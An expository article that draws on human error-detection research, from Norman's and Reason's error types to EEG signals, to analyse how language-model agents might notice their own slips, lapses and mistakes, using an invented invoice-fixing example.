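# Human error detection and situation awareness as models for self-monitoring in language-model agents

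## Slips, lapses and mistakes in people and in agents

In psychology, error detection is the process by which people realise they have made an error, whether by doing something or by failing to do it. Researchers have studied it in typists, students of statistics, nurses, ships' engineers and pilots. A related field studies situation awareness, which means perceiving the relevant facts of a changing situation, understanding them and anticipating what comes next. Both fields are relevant to language-model agents, in which a language model (a system trained to continue text) works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor and reading their results. Agents also make unintended errors, and correct some of them as they work.

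Noticing errors mid-task matters more as tasks lengthen, because uncaught errors add up. If every step carries a 1% chance of an error that ruins the work, a 50-step task succeeds about 60% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1%. The tasks are lengthening quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of frontier models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly.

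### Three errors in one trajectory

The discussion uses an invented example throughout. A web shop's invoices sometimes show a total that is one cent off, and a developer asks an agent to fix the fault. The agent reads the function that computes tax, finds that it rounds half-cents to the nearest even cent, and writes that this rule is the cause. It then writes a plan to change the rounding in `invoice/tax.py`, run the refund test (refunds use the same function), run the main tests, and report. It uses the right edit command but names `quote/tax.py`, a file in a neighbouring folder that contains the same line. The testing program then stops because a package is missing. The agent installs the package, runs the main tests, which pass, and reports success without running the refund test. Its diagnosis was also wrong, because the fault is in another function, which rounds each discounted item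 separately before adding the items up.

This record of reasoning, actions and tool results is the agent's trajectory. The edit to the wrong file is a slip, an action carried out differently from what was intended. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and sorted slips by their presumed source. The agent's slip looks much like one of his categories, the description error, in which a person's idea of the target is too loose. For example, someone might put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size.

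The refund test that never ran is a lapse, an intended action that someone forgets or leaves out. The wrong diagnosis is a mistake, an error in the plan. Even if the agent had carried out every step as intended, some invoices would still have been one cent off. Norman counted forgotten steps as slips, but James Reason, the psychologist whose scheme most later work follows, put them in a separate class. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, link each of Reason's types to a stage of action, with mistakes arising in planning, lapses in holding an intention in memory, and slips in execution.

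Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008) classifies errors mainly by plan and outcome. If the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If they went as planned but did not achieve the desired outcome, the error is probably a mistake. His medical examples include a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 (a slip) and a nurse who gives a dose late (a lapse). Deliberate rule-breaking falls outside the scheme. Alexander (1998) leaves it out of her study of pilots, *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, reasoning that people who break a rule on purpose need no help detecting it.

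An agent's intended action is the one specified by the user's instructions and the agent's own written plan. If the agent acts without writing a plan, an observer often cannot tell a slip from a mistake, because there is no record of whether the agent had the wrong idea or only acted on the wrong target. The comparison with human error also covers only the error's visible form. Blavier and colleagues borrow safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's distinction between an error's phenotype, its observable form, and its genotype, its cause. One phenotype can have several genotypes. Norman explained human slips by competing "schemas", memory structures that control practised actions and can trigger at the wrong moment. An agent that edits the wrong file shows the same phenotype as a human slip, but that alone is not evidence that the cause is the same.

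The error types correspond to three levels of performance, which Alexander traces to work by Rasmussen and Jensen in 1974. Slips and lapses occur in skill-based performance, the automatic running of well-practised routines. Rule-based performance applies a stored solution to a familiar problem, in the form "if the situation is A, then do B". In knowledge-based performance, the person has no stored rule and must work the problem out slowly. Mistakes occur at both of these levels. Reason's physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a kidney patient makes a rule-based mistake, and the junior doctor who does not know that the dose needs adjusting makes a knowledge-based one. The invoice diagnosis looks rule-based because it applies a good rule of thumb, that an odd cent suggests rounding, to a case it does not fit.

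For people, the levels describe how much conscious effort a task takes. They apply to agents less well than the error types do, because an agent produces a routine command and a novel diagnosis by the same basic procedure, though it may write more reasoning before a hard step than before an easy one. For agents, it is therefore safest to use the levels only to describe whether the task is routine, familiar or new.

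### How an agent produces its next step

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each run also produces many internal numbers, called activations, which researchers with access to the model can record.

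The context window is the text that the model can take into account at once. It holds the instructions, the agent's reasoning so far, its commands and their results. A file that the agent has not opened is not in the context window, so its contents can affect the next token only if the model can infer something about them from the context or from its training.

The model acts by writing a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and its settings. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the context. In the simplest arrangement, the model does nothing while the tool runs. It cannot check on the tool's progress, as a cook glances at the stove while chopping onions, unless the software adds a way to do so.

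Like a speaker, a model cannot take back what it has said, but its earlier output also remains part of its input. At every later step, the model rereads its claim that the rounding rule was at fault, alongside any evidence against it, and it can only add a correction further down. In long tasks, software often shortens or summarises the oldest text once the context window fills up, and a line such as "run the refund test" can disappear. Agents do recover from errors under these conditions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that proposed the time-horizon measure, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

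### What every detection needs

Alexander lists three components of any detection that works from feedback. There must be feedback about the action or its outcome, a reference (the result that the person anticipated), and something that compares the two. That third component is the comparator. In the invoice example all the parts could have been present:

| Error | Feedback | Reference | Result of comparing them |
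|---|---|---|---|
| Slip: edit to the wrong file | The editor's report of which file changed | The file named in the plan | Two different paths |
| Lapse: refund test not run | The tests run so far | The tests listed in the plan | One test missing |
| Mistake: wrong diagnosis | An invoice recomputed after the repair | The correct total | Still one cent off |

Comparing the edit with the plan can expose the slip and the lapse but not the mistake, because the plan contains the same wrong diagnosis. Detecting the mistake requires a reference from outside the plan, and here the agent would have had to recompute an invoice to get any feedback. This is one reason people catch their slips more readily than their mistakes. Lapses can be hard to detect for a different reason. Norman pointed out that an omitted action leaves little evidence of the error.

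If the agent recomputed the invoice, it would find the total still wrong, but it couldn't tell from that alone whether it had edited the wrong file or misdiagnosed the fault. Blavier and colleagues, following Abigail Sellen and Norman, separate detection (realising that something is wrong) from identification (knowing what is wrong) and recovery (putting it right or limiting the damage). Both people and agents can detect an error without identifying it.

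Norman added that the comparator must compare intention and action at the same level of description. He tells of a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the wing mirror but said "window" instead, and kept saying "window" each time the confused passenger needed the request repeated. In Norman's account, the driver was checking whether the word came out properly, and that check could not detect that it was the wrong word. His remedy was a set of comparators working at different levels. For speech, one would check pitch and loudness, another the choice of words, and another the meaning. Similarly, an agent that checks only whether its edit command ran without an error message can miss that it made the wrong edit.

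Norman also inferred that the mechanism that monitors an act must be separate from the one that selects and executes it, because people begin a slip and then catch it. An agent working alone has no obvious equivalent, since the same model writes the command and reads the result. The model does have more text in its context when it reads the result, but whether that provides enough separation has to be tested.

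### Routes to detection

*Detection of Everyday Errors* (Sellen, 1994) gives the fullest account of how people notice everyday errors. Sellen used a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes and grouped the ways people noticed them into three categories.

In action-based detection, a person notices the error from some aspect of the action itself. A typist can know that a finger has hit the wrong key without looking at the screen. The agent would do the equivalent if it wrote the command with `quote/tax.py` in it and then, before any result came back, wrote that the path should begin with `invoice`.

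Outcome-based detection, which starts from a result that does not fit, is more demanding. As Alexander summarises the conditions, the person must have expected a particular outcome, the actual outcome must be observable, the person must be watching, and the person must connect the surprise with the earlier action. An agent that recomputes an invoice, finds the odd cent still there and goes back to its diagnosis has met all four conditions. Sellen included a variant in which people look for errors they know they tend to make, as many do with the year when writing dates in January. Similarly, an agent known to edit the wrong file could list the changed files after every edit.

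Limiting functions are constraints in the world that block an action, such as a lock that the wrong key cannot turn. Many editing tools for agents reject a replacement when the file does not contain the text to be replaced. This check would have stopped the agent's slip if the two files had not contained the same line.

Blavier and colleagues count detection by another person as a further route, for errors that the person who made them did not notice in either the action or its outcome. Lapses fit the scheme poorly. In Alexander's account of Sellen's earlier work, people discover lapses mostly through reminders: an object associated with the forgotten task, an unmet goal, or a mental review of what they had meant to do.

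### Measuring a detector

Measuring error detection requires two rates: the share of errors that the detector flags (hits) and the share of correct steps that it flags (false alarms). A detector that flags every step catches every error, but it is useless because it also flags every correct step. Signal detection theory uses these rates to calculate two separate quantities. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well the detector tells errors from correct steps. The criterion measures how readily it flags a step as an error.

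The calculation converts each rate to a position on a bell curve, z, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 98% about 2, while 16% gives about −1 and 2% about −2. Then

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

criterion = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, 10 of them wrong. The three detectors below all have a d′ of about 2 and differ only in criterion.

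| Criterion | Hits | False alarms | Errors caught, of 10 | Correct steps flagged, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (lenient) | 98% | 50% | about 10 | 95 |
| 0 (neutral) | 84% | 16% | about 8 | about 30 |
| 1 (strict) | 50% | 2% | 5 | about 4 |

The neutral setting catches about three more errors than the strict one but raises about 26 more false alarms. A prompt that tells an agent to be more suspicious of its work may only have the same effect, increasing both errors caught and false alarms while leaving d′ unchanged.

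Many detectors give each step a score instead of a yes or no. They are usually judged by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct step. For example, if two errors score 0.9 and 0.4 and three correct steps score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs to compare. The error at 0.9 outranks all three correct steps and the error at 0.4 outranks two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the scores of errors and of correct steps follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92. This high figure applies to every row of the table above, including the one with 95 false alarms, because AUROC does not depend on how rare errors are or where the user sets the threshold.

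### A test for a workable counterpart

A human mechanism of error detection has a workable counterpart in an agent if some process in or around the agent meets four conditions.

1. It compares things of the same kind, in Norman's sense: a file path with a file path, or a result with a predicted result.
2. It uses information that the agent has at that moment. A comparison with the correct answer, which an experimenter holds and the agent does not, can measure errors but cannot help the agent to catch them.
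3. It catches errors that the agent would otherwise miss. A warning about a command that the editor was going to refuse anyway adds nothing.
4. It does so at a bearable rate of false alarms. What is bearable depends on what follows an alarm. Rereading a file costs little, whereas stopping to ask a person costs a good deal, and an agent that "corrects" a step that was right has created a new error. Reason warns that false alarms erode operators' trust in their warning systems.

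A check that compares each changed file with the files named in the plan would have caught the unnoticed slip in the invoice task. It only needs to compare file paths, and both sets of paths are in the agent's context. It would raise false alarms when the agent had good reason to make an edit that it hadn't planned, and only a trial on many tasks could establish how often that happens. The check would not have caught the wrong diagnosis.

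## Formal models of how a system can judge its own choice wrong

Comparing the changed files with a plan works because the plan is a separate record of what the agent intended. People often catch errors without any such record. For example, someone who has to press a left or right button as fast as possible often knows at once, without being told, that they pressed the wrong one. This is puzzling because if people press the button that their evidence favours, consulting the same evidence again should only confirm the choice.

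Psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed four formal models of how a system can judge its own choice wrong. Each adds something different to the evidence behind the choice: more evidence, a measure of competition between responses, a learned forecast of the outcome, or a separate evaluation.

### Evidence that arrives after the choice

The drift-diffusion model treats a decision between two options as a running total of noisy evidence. Evidence for one option pushes the total up and evidence for the other pushes it down. The person responds when the total reaches an upper or a lower bound:

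total at the next step = total now + δ + noise

respond when the total reaches +θ or −θ

Here δ, the drift, is the average evidence per step, and θ is the distance to each bound. A lower θ gives faster responses and more errors. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, point out that if confidence were simply the size of the total at the moment of response, it would be the same for every choice, right or wrong, because the total is always at the bound then.

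However, evidence can keep adding to the total after the choice is made. The psychologist Patrick Rabbitt, who studied error correction from the 1960s onwards, compared evidence to the votes of a committee that sometimes decides too early. He and his colleague Vyas wrote that "as subsequent votes come in, a more accurate consensus will accumulate". When noise has caused the error, the drift is still towards the right answer, so later evidence tends to reverse the first choice.

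Suppose the upper bound is the right answer, δ is 0.1 per step, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 per step and θ is 1. After a wrong response, the total is −1. Twenty steps later, it averages +1 and has a 77% chance of being above zero. After a right response, the total moves from +1 to an average of +3 over the same number of steps and has about a 1% chance of being below zero. A monitor that checks the total after twenty steps and reports an error if its sign has changed would therefore catch 77% of errors and wrongly flag about 1% of correct responses. Checking after only five steps would catch 23% of errors at the same rate of false alarms.

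So the model predicts that people catch more errors when they have more evidence after responding. Rabbitt and Vyas found that people corrected more of their errors when the stimulus stayed visible for longer. The late evidence can also be information that has reached the eyes but has not yet influenced the decision. Yeung and Summerfield describe an experiment by Resulaj and colleagues in which people judged the direction of moving dots by pushing a handle towards one of two targets. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, yet people sometimes swerved to the other target, more often from wrong to right than the reverse.

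Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, extend the model with another bound that later evidence must cross before a person reports an error. They also list other sources of evidence that could add to the total after the stimulus has gone, including a fading memory of it, the time the decision took, and facts that come to mind late.

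One objection is that the simplest version treats detecting an error and correcting it as the same thing. Yeung and Summerfield note that people correct some errors within 10 to 20 milliseconds, which is too fast for a considered judgement, and sometimes correct errors without becoming aware of them. They conclude that some further process must come between correction and awareness.

Late evidence also helps only if it favours the correct answer. The agent that blamed the tax function could keep reading that function and find more signs of half-cent rounding. In the model, the drift would then favour the wrong answer, and further votes from the same committee would only strengthen the wrong diagnosis.

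### Conflict between responses

Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, proposed a monitor that does not need to know the right answer. Their simulation performs the flanker task, in which a person presses one button if the middle letter of a row is H and another if it is S, and tries to ignore the letters on either side. In the row SHS, the outer letters push towards the wrong button. The simulation has one unit for each response. Each unit's activation rises with the evidence for its response, and the two units inhibit each other. Conflict is the scaled product of their activations:

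conflict = k × activation of H × activation of S

The constant k reflects the strength of the inhibition. A unit with negative activation counts as zero, so conflict is high only when both units are active. The following activations are invented, with k set to 1, for the row SHS, where H is right.

| Moment | Correct trial: H, S | Conflict | Error trial: H, S | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the press | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.05 |
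| Shortly after | 0.8, −0.1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Later | 0.9, −0.2 | 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.16 |

On the correct trial, H has suppressed S by the time of the press, so the competition is over. On the error trial, the outer letters and some noise carry S to its threshold early. Processing of the middle letter continues and raises H while S is still active. A monitor that adds up the conflict after the press gets 0 on the correct trial and 0.46 on the error trial, so a cutoff of 0.2 would distinguish the two trials.

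This is an exception to Alexander's rule that detection from feedback needs a reference. The monitor multiplies two numbers and has no record of which response was intended or correct. It works because when conflict occurs after a response, that response was usually an error.

The monitor's accuracy depends on when it starts counting conflict. In a simulation that stressed accuracy over speed, one threshold caught 75% of errors and flagged 4.5% of correct responses. Because only 90 of every 1,000 responses were errors, this produced 68 true alarms and 41 false ones. Some conflict lingers briefly even after correct responses. When Yeung and colleagues delayed the count by six processing cycles, or about a tenth of a second, the monitor caught 95% of errors and fewer than 3% of its alarms were false. Rabbitt's participants, given enough time, caught 80–95% of their errors, and 7–9% of their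 alarms were false. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity does not prove that people detect errors through conflict.

The theory predicts, surprisingly, that an error on an easy row such as HHH produces more conflict afterwards than an error on SHS, because the unambiguous letters activate the right response faster. Brain recordings had already shown a larger error signal after errors on easy rows, and critics had taken this as evidence against the theory.

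The simulation also predicts that people who aim for accuracy will catch a larger share of their errors. Across 12 conditions of one of Rabbitt's experiments, detection rates were lower where error rates were higher, with a correlation of −0.63. Desender and colleagues reason from accumulating evidence and expect nearly the opposite, that people should judge their own accuracy better under time pressure. Haste produces errors even when the evidence is strong, and strong evidence soon contradicts them. The two predictions may apply to different tasks. The letters in a flanker task are always legible, whereas in a hard perceptual task careful people err mostly when the evidence is poor.

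Conflict, like the late votes, depends on the correct response becoming active at some point. If the wrong response stays dominant, no conflict arises and the monitor doesn't detect the error.

### Outcomes that are worse than expected

Holroyd and Coles (2002), in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, start from learning. In their model, several "motor controllers" compete to choose the response, while a separate component, the critic, learns how well each situation tends to turn out. An error signal arises when the critic has to lower its forecast. The calculation is a temporal-difference error, which in its simplest form is

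prediction error = reward received + value of the new situation − value of the previous situation

A negative result means things have turned out worse than expected. Suppose a person sees a picture of a house and wins one cent for pressing left or loses one for pressing right. At first all values are zero, so pressing right doesn't change the forecast, and the loss that follows gives −1 + 0 − 0 = −1. After practice, the critic values the house at +0.8, because a win usually follows, and "house, then right button" at −1. Pressing right on impulse now gives 0 + (−1) − 0.8 = −1.8 immediately. When the loss arrives, the result is −1 + 0 − (−1) = 0, because the critic had already predicted it.

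The error signal should therefore move from the feedback to the response as a person learns the task. Holroyd and Coles tested this with 15 people who learned by trial and error which button went with which picture. For some pictures, pressing one button always won, and for others the feedback was random. As the model predicted, the brain's error signal moved to the button press for the pictures with a winning button and stayed with the feedback for the random ones.

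The model also explains why someone would press a button that the critic already values at −1. The controllers choose noisily, and people in the experiment had only 600 milliseconds to respond. The critic assesses a response that other components have selected, so monitoring is separate from action, as Norman inferred from everyday slips.

Yeung and colleagues point out that when Holroyd and Coles simulated the flanker task with their 2002 model, they gave the model outside information about whether each response was correct. The model therefore assumes part of what it needs to explain. In *A Mechanism for Error Detection in Speeded Response Time Tasks*, Holroyd, Yeung and colleagues (2005) instead had the monitor detect errors by recognising combinations of circumstances that it had learned to associate with bad outcomes. This suits routine tasks with many repetitions, but it helps less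 with a new diagnosis in an unfamiliar program, where the monitor has no history of bad outcomes to learn from.

### A second reading of the same facts

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, ask how confident a system should be in its own choice, given the information it has. The correct answer, d, is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The system receives a noisy reading of d, X_act, and chooses +1 if the reading is above zero and −1 if it is below. Confidence is the probability that the choice matches d. Fleming and Daw compare three models that calculate this probability from different information.

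In the first-order model, the reading that produced the choice also produces the confidence. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, confidence in a choice of +1 is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × X_act))

An X_act reading of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0.73, and a reading of 2 gives 0.98. The system chooses +1 only when X_act is above zero, so the formula never gives that choice a confidence below 0.5. The system can therefore be unsure of its choice, but it can't rate the other option as more likely.

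The post-decisional model adds a new reading, X_new, to the original one, X_act. If X_act was 0.5 and X_new is −1, the sum is −0.5 and confidence falls to 0.27. The model works like Rabbitt's committee but leaves out the timing.

In the second-order model, the evaluation has no access to X_act. It has its own reading, X_conf, together with the choice itself and knowledge of how reliable such choices usually are. From these it works out how likely the choice is to be right, much as one person might judge another's answer. Suppose that both readings have a noise of 1 and that their noise is independent. Choices are then right 84% of the time, so the bare fact that the system chose +1 gives odds of 0.84 to 0.16, or 5.3 to 1, that +1 is correct. The evaluation's own reading then adjusts those odds:

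odds that +1 was right = 5.3 × e^(2 × X_conf)

confidence = odds / (1 + odds)

| X_conf | Odds that the choice was right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 39 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 5.3 | 0.84 |
| −1 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In the last two rows, the system judges that its choice was probably wrong. Its confidence falls below 0.5 only when X_conf is below about −0.83, because a contrary reading has to be strong enough to outweigh the system's good record.

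How many errors the system detects depends on how precise the evaluation is and how much noise the evaluation shares with the choice. The rates below follow from the model if the system reports an error whenever confidence is below 0.5.

| Evaluation signal | Errors caught | Correct choices flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same noise as the choice, independent of it | 57% | 3% |
| Same noise, correlation of 0.6 with the choice | 30% | 3% |
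| Half the noise, independent | 94% | 1% |
| Identical to the choice signal | 0% | 0% |

The first row corresponds to a d′ of 2 with a fairly strict criterion. In the second row, the evaluation is as accurate about the truth as before, but it shares noise with the choice, so the two tend to be wrong on the same occasions and the proportion of errors caught falls by almost half. When the two signals are identical, the model becomes first-order and detects no errors.

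The system's confidence also depends on how reliable it believes it is. If it wrongly believed that its choices were right 98% of the time instead of 84%, its confidence at an X_conf of −1 would be about 0.85 instead of 0.42. Fleming and Daw use such mistaken beliefs to explain why some people are consistently overconfident or underconfident even when they can tell their good choices from their bad ones.

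All three models predict that, as the evidence gets stronger, average confidence rises for correct choices and falls for errors, so finding that pattern doesn't show which model is right. Both the post-decisional and the second-order model allow error detection. Only the second-order model predicts that making a choice changes a person's confidence in it, because the choice carries information about a reading that the evaluation cannot access directly. It predicts that people who rate their confidence after answering, rather than before, will be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones and less confident overall.

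The evidence supports the first of these predictions better than the second. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment in which people judged whether a word solved an anagram. Confidence followed accuracy more closely when people decided before rating their confidence, but the drop in overall confidence was not statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) reports two experiments in which people judged their own accuracy better when they had information about their action. Confidence fell as predicted in only one of them.

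The second-order model also resembles conflict monitoring, since in both a disagreement between signals reveals the error, but Fleming and Daw's system uses the disagreement to calculate a probability. Their theory describes what a system should calculate and leaves open how a brain does so. They worked it out only for choices between two options.

### Token probabilities as a first-order signal

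Once the software has picked a language model's next token, no further evidence arrives for that choice and the competition between candidates ends, so the model can only judge the choice wrong while processing later text. Kumaran, Patraucean, Daw and colleagues (2026) use the second-order model to explain how this could work in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*.

In their account, the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer serve as X_act. The second signal comes from the model's computation on the text just after the answer, which can draw on the whole question and answer. They compare producing an answer to recall in human memory, and looking back at it to recognition. People can fail to recall a name and still recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

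The argument for a second signal starts from greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. The probabilities therefore always favour what the model wrote, and a system that relied only on them could not conclude that it was wrong. If a model does detect its errors, it must be using another signal. Kumaran and colleagues found evidence of such a signal. The model's stated confidence predicted whether it would reject its own answer far better than the token probabilities did.

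The premise holds strictly only under greedy decoding. Software often samples the next token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Suppose that, when the agent writes the file path, the model gives `invoice` a probability of 0.7 and `quote` 0.3. Greedy decoding always writes `invoice`, but random sampling writes `quote` three times in ten. In those cases the command contains `quote` even though `invoice` was more probable, and software that stored the probabilities could flag the slip without a second evaluation.

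Even greedy decoding can miss a model's most probable answer, because it picks the most probable token one position at a time. Suppose the first token of one answer has a probability of 0.6 and the token that completes it has a probability of 0.5, for a combined probability of 0.30. A rival answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9 has a combined probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding picks the first answer, although the second is more probable. This probably mattered little in the experiments of Kumaran and colleagues, where answers were typically one to three tokens long, but it could matter more for a long command or a paragraph of diagnosis.

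A system that cannot conclude "I was wrong" can still have information about its errors. In the two-option example above, ranking choices by first-order confidence separates errors from correct choices with an AUROC of about 0.80, although confidence never falls below 0.5. Similarly, in one of the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.76, slightly better than the 0.74 for the model's stated confidence. A designer could therefore have an agent recheck every answer below some probability and catch a useful share of errors with a purely first-order signal, though that signal would not give the agent a reason to prefer a different answer.

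Error detection alone doesn't justify the label "second-order", because the post-decisional model also allows it. The experiment resembles the second-order case in one way, since the researchers showed the language model its earlier answer as text in a new prompt, without the probabilities that had produced it. But the same model, given the same question, can recompute much of that information. A more direct test would follow Fleming and Daw's distinctive prediction and compare the model's confidence in an answer before and after it commits to it.

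How many errors an agent can catch by reviewing its choice depends on how correlated the two signals are. If a model has learned something false in training, the error can affect both the answer and the later evaluation, like the shared noise that cut the detection rate from 57% to 30%. The agent that blames the tax function may find its diagnosis just as convincing on a second reading. Recomputing the invoice gives it a total that does not depend on what the model believes about rounding.

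## Brain recordings of people making errors

Psychologists developed two of these models, conflict monitoring and the prediction-error account, largely to explain a brief change in scalp voltage after a person presses the wrong button. The change comes within about a tenth of a second, before the person gets any feedback. A second change follows a few tenths of a second later and is more closely related to whether the person is aware of the error.

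### From scalp voltage to an error signal

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the voltage at electrodes on the scalp. The change after an error is only a few microvolts (millionths of a volt), and other brain activity easily hides it on a single trial. Researchers therefore collect many trials, extract the segment of the recording around each button press, and line up the segments at the press. For example, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, used segments from 200 milliseconds before each press to 600 milliseconds after it. They measured voltages relative to the average in the last 100 milliseconds before the press, removed the traces of eye blinks, and averaged the error trials and the correct trials separately.

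Averaging works because activity unrelated to the press is as likely to raise the voltage as to lower it, so it mostly cancels out over many trials. If this activity has a standard deviation of 10 microvolts on one trial, its average over 100 trials has a standard deviation of 1 microvolt, and a 2-microvolt change that follows every error begins to stand out. Subtracting the correct average from the error average then removes much of the activity common to both, such as that produced by the finger movement.

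Most studies use the flanker task. Under modest time pressure, people can get more than 20% of rows such as SHS wrong. Brain recordings of errors differ from those of correct responses in two main ways. The error-related negativity (ERN) is a negative voltage over the front and middle of the scalp that begins at about the time of the response and peaks within 100 milliseconds. The error positivity (Pe) is a slower positive voltage that appears further back on the head, about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the error.

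The ERN probably comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Yeung and Summerfield cite simultaneous EEG and brain scanning, in which the size of the ERN on single trials varied only with activity in that region. The source of the Pe is less certain. In their review *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017) report that most studies place it further forward in the anterior cingulate. Yeung and Summerfield note that it may instead be a form of the P3, a wave that follows significant events and involves wide areas of the parietal and frontal lobes.

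In the 1960s, Rabbitt inferred from behaviour alone that people have an internal error monitor, because they corrected their errors without feedback. Around 1990, two research groups found its electrical trace in brain recordings. Falkenstein and colleagues described both the error-related negativity (ERN) and the error positivity (Pe) in 1991, and Gehring and colleagues published their study of the ERN in 1993. Both groups interpreted the ERN as the output of a comparator that had found a mismatch between the response made and the correct one. However, later studies found a smaller wave with the same timing and location after correct responses, which would not occur if the ERN signalled only a mismatch.

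Somon and colleagues also describe early evidence that the two waves reflect different processes. Sometimes the muscles of the wrong finger twitch but the person doesn't press the button. These partial errors produce an ERN but no Pe.

### The dispute over awareness

In 2001, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues tested whether the ERN depends on noticing the error. They used the antisaccade task, in which a person must look away from a spot when it appears. People often glance at the spot first. As Yeung and Summerfield recount, participants corrected all of these glances but noticed only half. The ERN was equally large whether or not they noticed the error, but a clear Pe appeared only after noticed errors.

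Researchers long assumed from such results that awareness has no effect on the ERN (Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier, 2013, *Error awareness and the insula*). But noticed errors produced a larger ERN in some later experiments, including another antisaccade study and several with faint or masked stimuli. Kirschner, Humann and colleagues (2020), in *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, list seven studies that found no relation between awareness and the ERN and four that found one.

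Kirschner and colleagues ran their own experiment with a task that produces many unnoticed errors. Participants judged whether a number was above or below 55, but had to press a third button if the number repeated the previous one or was 49 or 62. After each response they said whether they had been right. The 63 people in the analysis noticed 58% of their errors. Among the 32 who also had an EEG, the ERN was somewhat larger after noticed errors than after unnoticed ones, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. It was significant in a further analysis that accounted for the varying pause before each number. The difference in the Pe was already significant in the first analysis.

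Averaging may hide part of the relation between brain activity and awareness of errors. *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2020) found no reliable difference in the ERN between noticed and unnoticed errors. But in the same recordings, theta activity (rhythms of 4 to 8 cycles per second) was stronger after noticed errors.

How people report errors also affects the results. In many studies, they press an extra button only when they think they have made an error. Someone who is unsure or slow may not press it, so the errors counted as "unnoticed" may include some that the person partly noticed. Klein and colleagues suggest another reason for the conflicting results. When a stimulus is hard to see, the person has little evidence of what the right response was, which could both shrink the ERN and make the error harder to notice. ERN size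 and awareness would then vary together even if the ERN did not cause awareness.

### The Pe as evidence of an error

The Pe could reflect a person's conclusion that they made an error, or the evidence on which they base that conclusion. *Decision processes in human performance monitoring* (Steinhauser and Yeung, 2010) separated the two by changing how readily people reported errors. Participants judged which of two boxes was brighter and then reported any errors, with payments that encouraged them to report either freely or cautiously.

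If four errors leave evidence of strength 1, 2, 3 and 4, a person with a lenient criterion of 1.5 will report three of them, and a person with a strict criterion of 2.5 will report two.

| Criterion | Errors reported | Average evidence, all errors | Average evidence, reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (1.5) | 3 of 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Strict (2.5) | 2 of 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

When people reported fewer of their errors, the Pe's average over all errors stayed the same and its average over reported errors rose, as expected if the Pe reflected the evidence. If it reflected the conclusion, the average over all errors should have fallen.

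*Error awareness as evidence accumulation* (Steinhauser and Yeung, 2012) reports a follow-up experiment that tried to change the evidence itself. Eighteen people did the brightness task under high and low time pressure. The response models predict that errors made in haste leave stronger evidence of the error, because the wrong response has a smaller lead for later evidence to overturn.

| | High time pressure | Low time pressure |
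|---|---|---|
| Wrong brightness judgements | 33% | 22% |
| Errors reported (hits) | 82% | 77% |
| Correct responses reported as errors (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.23 | 3.15 |
| Criterion | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Average Pe, all errors | 1.81 microvolts | 1.25 microvolts |

The Pe was larger under high pressure, as predicted, and the difference was just as large among reported errors alone. The behavioural results support the prediction less clearly, because sensitivity did not change reliably and the reports alone could mean that people became more cautious about reporting errors under low pressure. But caution alone probably does not explain the lower average Pe over all errors under low pressure, since a change in caution left that average unchanged in the earlier experiment.

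The Pe also predicted, to some extent, which individual errors people would report. But a classifier using the voltage between 250 and 350 milliseconds after a single response distinguished errors from correct responses with an AUROC of only 0.61. The participants' own d′ was more than 3, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99 if the evidence follows bell curves of equal width. A single trial's recording therefore captures only a small part of the information people use.

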